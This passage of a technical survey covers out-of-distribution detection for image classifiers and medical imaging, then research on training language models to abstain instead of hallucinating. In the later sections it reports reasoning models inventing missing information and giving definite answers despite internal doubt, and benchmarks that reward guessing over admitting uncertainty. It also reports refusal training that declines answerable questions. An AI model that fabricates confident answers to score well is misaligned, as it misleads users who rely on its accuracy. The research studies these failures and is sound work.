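Unfamiliar classes that resemble familiar ones are harder to cover, because the selection tends to remove their names. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog. The name of any other breed is probably similar to more than 5% of the class names, so it is unlikely to be selected as a negative label, and a photograph of that breed will match ImageNet's breeds better than any negative label. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and ten others as unfamiliar, NegLabel lowered the FPR95 from 60.0% to 40.2%, but still accepted about two in five unfamiliar images.

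Other methods use a model to generate the labels. ZOC, an earlier method, uses a captioning model to generate labels for each image, and it accepted 85% of the unfamiliar images in the same ImageNet comparison. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to generate negative labels from the names of the valid classes, compares them with those names, and uses the result in object detection.

NegLabel relies on CLIP having already learned to match images with the negative words, such as a teapot with "crockery". The low error rates are therefore evidence that a broadly trained model can separate the valid classes from other categories it has learned. They are much weaker evidence about kinds of objects absent from CLIP's training data, whose similarity scores to both the valid classes and the negative words may be meaningless.

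### An outlier expert for medical images

MARVEL, the medical imaging system of Anudeep and Sundaresan, returns to real photographs as negatives and gives the network two ways to reject them. A shared network computes features for four small classifiers, called experts. Three of them choose among the valid classes and a rejection class. The fourth, the outlier expert, only decides whether an image is familiar. Photographs from 100 ImageNet classes make up half of each training batch and serve as negatives for all four experts.

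The three classifying experts differ in how they treat rare diseases. In the training data, the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. When an image belongs to class $y$, the loss raises the logit of each competing class $c$ by

$$\tau \log \frac{n_c}{n_y}$$

where $n_c$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of training images. The three experts use $\tau$ values of 0, 1 and 2. For an image of the rarest class, the most common class gets an advantage of 0, 3.9 or 7.8, and the expert has to learn a correspondingly higher logit for the rare class to overcome it.

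To detect outliers, MARVEL averages the three rejection-class probabilities and then averages the result with the outlier expert's probability. If the rejection classes get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the outlier expert gives 0.7, the score is (0.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.5. In tests, removing the outlier expert lowered the average AUROC by 9 to 11 percentage points, even though the other three experts still had their rejection classes.

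Anudeep and Sundaresan tested the system on images of the retina, skin lesions and bowel tissue. The table shows the AUROC for five kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Unfamiliar images | Retina | Skin | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Damaged versions of familiar images | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| Similar subject, different kind of image | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.971 |
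| More distant medical images | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.926 |
| Withheld classes from the same data set | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.692 |

The near-perfect results on everyday photographs are weak evidence of how well the method handles new kinds of input. The shared network was trained on ImageNet before any medical images, the negatives also came from ImageNet, and the test photographs, from MS-COCO, show many of the same things. The results on damaged images and other medical images are better evidence, since those images look nothing like the negatives. Outlier exposure did much worse in the comparison, with an AUROC of only 0.554 on everyday photographs for the skin data. That is surprisingly low for a method designed to learn from such outliers, so the result may partly reflect how it was set up for these small, uneven data sets.

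The withheld classes, which are diseases or tissue types that the researchers left out of training, are the hardest for the system to detect. Their images come from the same camera as the familiar images, show the same body part and look much like them. Some can easily be mistaken for a rare known disease, which may have as few as four training images. Photographs of everyday objects do not help the network learn to distinguish withheld classes from known ones. At the usual threshold, MARVEL accepted 91% of the images from withheld retinal classes, 95% from withheld skin classes and 84% from withheld tissue classes.

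## 2023 to 2026: training language models to say they do not know

The systems described so far choose from a fixed list of classes. A language model instead writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so it can already write "I don't know" without an extra output for rejecting questions, but it often lacks training on when to do so.

### Questions that a model should not answer

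A question can be unfamiliar because the model lacks the answer, such as the birthday of someone its training text barely mentions. Other questions have no answer, such as one in a test set about the lifespan of the Leogoteo, an animal that does not exist. Others omit a necessary detail, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog that doesn't state the dog's weight, on which the dose depends. A model hallucinates when it answers any of these questions with a plausible falsehood, and abstains when it declines to give a definite answer or asks for the missing detail.

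Abstaining is different from refusing a harmful request, which a model may understand and be able to fulfil. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared the two in the internal activations of three models. They subtracted a model's average activations on answerable questions from those on unanswerable ones to get a direction they could add to its activations on any question. They obtained a second direction from harmful and harmless requests. They tested both on the question of who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. One model replied that there was no record of such a person when they added the first direction, and that it could not provide that information when they added the second. The two directions overlap only partly, so success at refusing harmful requests is weak evidence that a model will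 abstain when it should.

### An extra token

The closest counterpart to a rejection class is the IDK ("I don't know") token that Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added to the vocabulary of existing models. They continued training on ordinary text, where the correct answer at each position is simply the next token. Whenever the model's most probable token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to IDK. If $p_{\text{gold}}$ is the probability of the correct token and $p_{\max}$ the highest probability of any token, the part they moved is

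$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{gold}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

and the loss is

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{gold}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{IDK}}$$

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Germany" and 0.2 to "France". Then $\lambda$ is 0.3, and the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. If the model had ranked "France" first, $\lambda$ would be zero, and the loss would include a penalty, $-\log(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$, for any probability on IDK. Without this penalty and the factor of ½, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

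The factor of ½ means that IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token. IDK can still become the most probable output when the model can't tell several cases apart. Suppose the model cannot distinguish 100 people, of whom ten were born in London and the other 90 each in a different city. It gives London a probability of 0.1 and every other city 0.01, so $\lambda$ is 0.45 for each of the 90. If we ignore the extra penalty, the average target over all 100 people is about 0.41 for IDK, 0.1 for London and less than 0.01 for each other city.

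Cohen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on factual questions rephrased as sentences to complete. They compared the IDK token with two methods that need no such training. One applies a threshold to the probability of the first token. The other samples several answers and accepts one only if more than half agree in meaning. The table converts their precision and recall figures into shares of all questions.

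| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | No answer | PopQA: right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0% | 35.5% | 64.5% | 0% |
| Threshold | 41.1% | 17.3% | 41.6% | 20.6% | 11.3% | 68.1% |
| Agreement among samples | 52.5% | 24.1% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 9.3% | 70.3% |
| IDK token | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% |

On TriviaQA, the IDK token removed more than half of the errors without losing any right answers. On PopQA, it removed over 90% of the errors but also lost more than two fifths of the right answers. The threshold lost as many right answers on PopQA and left twice as many errors. The IDK token had a smaller advantage over comparing samples, which requires generating several answers to every question. Training with the IDK token became unstable and failed on the two smallest models, which have 70 and 160 million parameters.

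IDK has the form of a rejection class. Its target divides probability between IDK and the correct token, much like the target that Hosseini and colleagues used for their NULL class in 2017. But the training text contains no negative examples. Every sentence is a valid input with a correct continuation, and IDK receives part of the target only when the model being trained predicts the wrong token. Cohen and colleagues relate their method to work on calibration and on models that can decline to answer, not to rejection classes, so it is analogous to negative training but not derived from it.

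### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built their training examples from questions that the model got wrong:

1. They asked the model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones.
2. They added "I am sure" after the correct answer to each question it had got right, and "I am unsure" after the correct answer to each one it had got wrong.
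3. They trained the model on the result.

In another version, they replaced the correct answers to the failed questions with phrases such as "The answer is unknown", so that the model learned to refuse outright. Both versions resemble training face detectors on false alarms, because the system is trained to reject examples it got wrong. However, a false alarm contains no face whichever detector raised it, while a question that one model fails may be easy for a larger one. The negatives here mark the limits of one model's knowledge, so a designer has to collect them again for each model.

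Zhang and colleagues tested whether refusal carried over to new subjects by training on about half of the subjects in each of two data sets and testing on the rest. ParaRel has questions about facts such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows results for the version that refuses outright, using a model with 13 billion parameters, again as shares of all questions.

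| Test questions | Ordinary training: right | Wrong | Refusal training: right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained subjects | 66.5% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 41.8% | 58.2% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MMLU, trained subjects | 43.0% | 57.0% | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 51.2% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 15.8% | 51.7% |

Errors also fell steeply on the new subjects, but more than a third of the right answers were lost. The trained model tended to refuse questions that the original model would have got wrong. On the new ParaRel subjects, the original model was right on 34% of all questions but on 69% of those that the trained model answered. By the same figures, it would have been right on only about 20% of those that the trained model refused.

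The main version, with "sure" and "unsure", gave less consistent results. Zhang and colleagues measured how reliably it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On new subjects, this version beat ordinary training in four of six comparisons and lost in the other two, both with smaller models.

They also tested the models on kinds of questions missing from the training set, such as the one about the Leogoteo or why mice can catch cats. The 13-billion-parameter model refused 96% to 98% of these after R-Tuning, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary training. But the tests contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. One of the sources, SelfAware, includes 2,337 answerable questions that the test left out. The outright-refusal version declined many answerable questions in other tests, so these refusal rates cannot show how well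 the models learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled a broader test from 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions, both answerable and unanswerable. They grouped the reasons for abstaining into six:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
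- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Unanswerable mathematics and science questions were created by deleting the information that came before the final question. A smaller language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Most did well on questions that nobody can answer and unevenly on the rest. On one medical data set with missing details, they almost never abstained. Size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average score.

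Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. In some responses, they invented the deleted information and used it to solve the problem. In others, they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* suggests that this happens because the training typically rewards only correct final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

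If the reward is the cause, a different reward should help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Kirichenko and colleagues also got models to abstain more often than they did by default, with little loss of precision, just by describing in the instructions when to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Abstention improved for most of the six reasons to abstain but fell for questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. As in the coverage problem, learning to abstain for some reasons had not taught the model to abstain for another.

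### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' guessing to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 68 on average if it guesses and 60 if it abstains, so a developer who chooses the highest-scoring model will tend to choose one that guesses, even though it makes 32 errors on average and the abstaining model makes none.

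Their remedy is to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer and to state this in the question. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.75$ the deduction is 3 points. The model that guesses then scores 68 − 3 × 32 = −28, and the one that abstains still scores 60. This is Chow's rule of 1970 with different units. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

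A newer version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests the argument on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, before | Right, with check | Wrong, before | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
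| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so the models would score worse with it on an ordinary leaderboard. Stating the deduction was not enough without the check. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four unchecked models scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered.

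The paper also explains why a model makes such errors before anyone scores it. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The proof treats the model as a classifier that separates valid statements from random false ones, much like a network trained on random negatives, although no model trains on the false statements in the proof.

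*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains models on questions that each come with a stated reward, between 0.2 and 0.8, for answering "I don't know". Its test mixes 3,678 unanswerable questions with 4,542 answerable ones, so a model can't do well by always abstaining.

### Results from 2026

The best models now make few errors of this kind on factual questions. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model had the lowest rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Error rates vary widely among other models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify invented species of microbe and offered "NA" for unknown species, much like a rejection class. Overall, 66% of replies were correctly "NA". GPT-5-nano wrongly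 classified 0.5% of the invented species, while a small Llama model wrongly classified 92%. These results measure how well finished models abstain, but not how much of that ability came from training on examples of abstention.

Evidence is mixed on whether models trained to abstain can generalize that skill. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model, which became better at declining unanswerable questions, including those in SelfAware, and at explaining what was missing. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on questions about time and outperformed the much larger GPT-4o on them, but the trained models "generalize poorly across domains".

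Steering experiments by Lim and colleagues suggest that different reasons for abstaining share part of their representation inside a model. They combined directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises. Adding the shared part made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered. One internal change can therefore make a model abstain on many kinds of question, but because the trivia questions had answers, the experiment did not test whether a model would make that change itself when given a new kind of unanswerable question.
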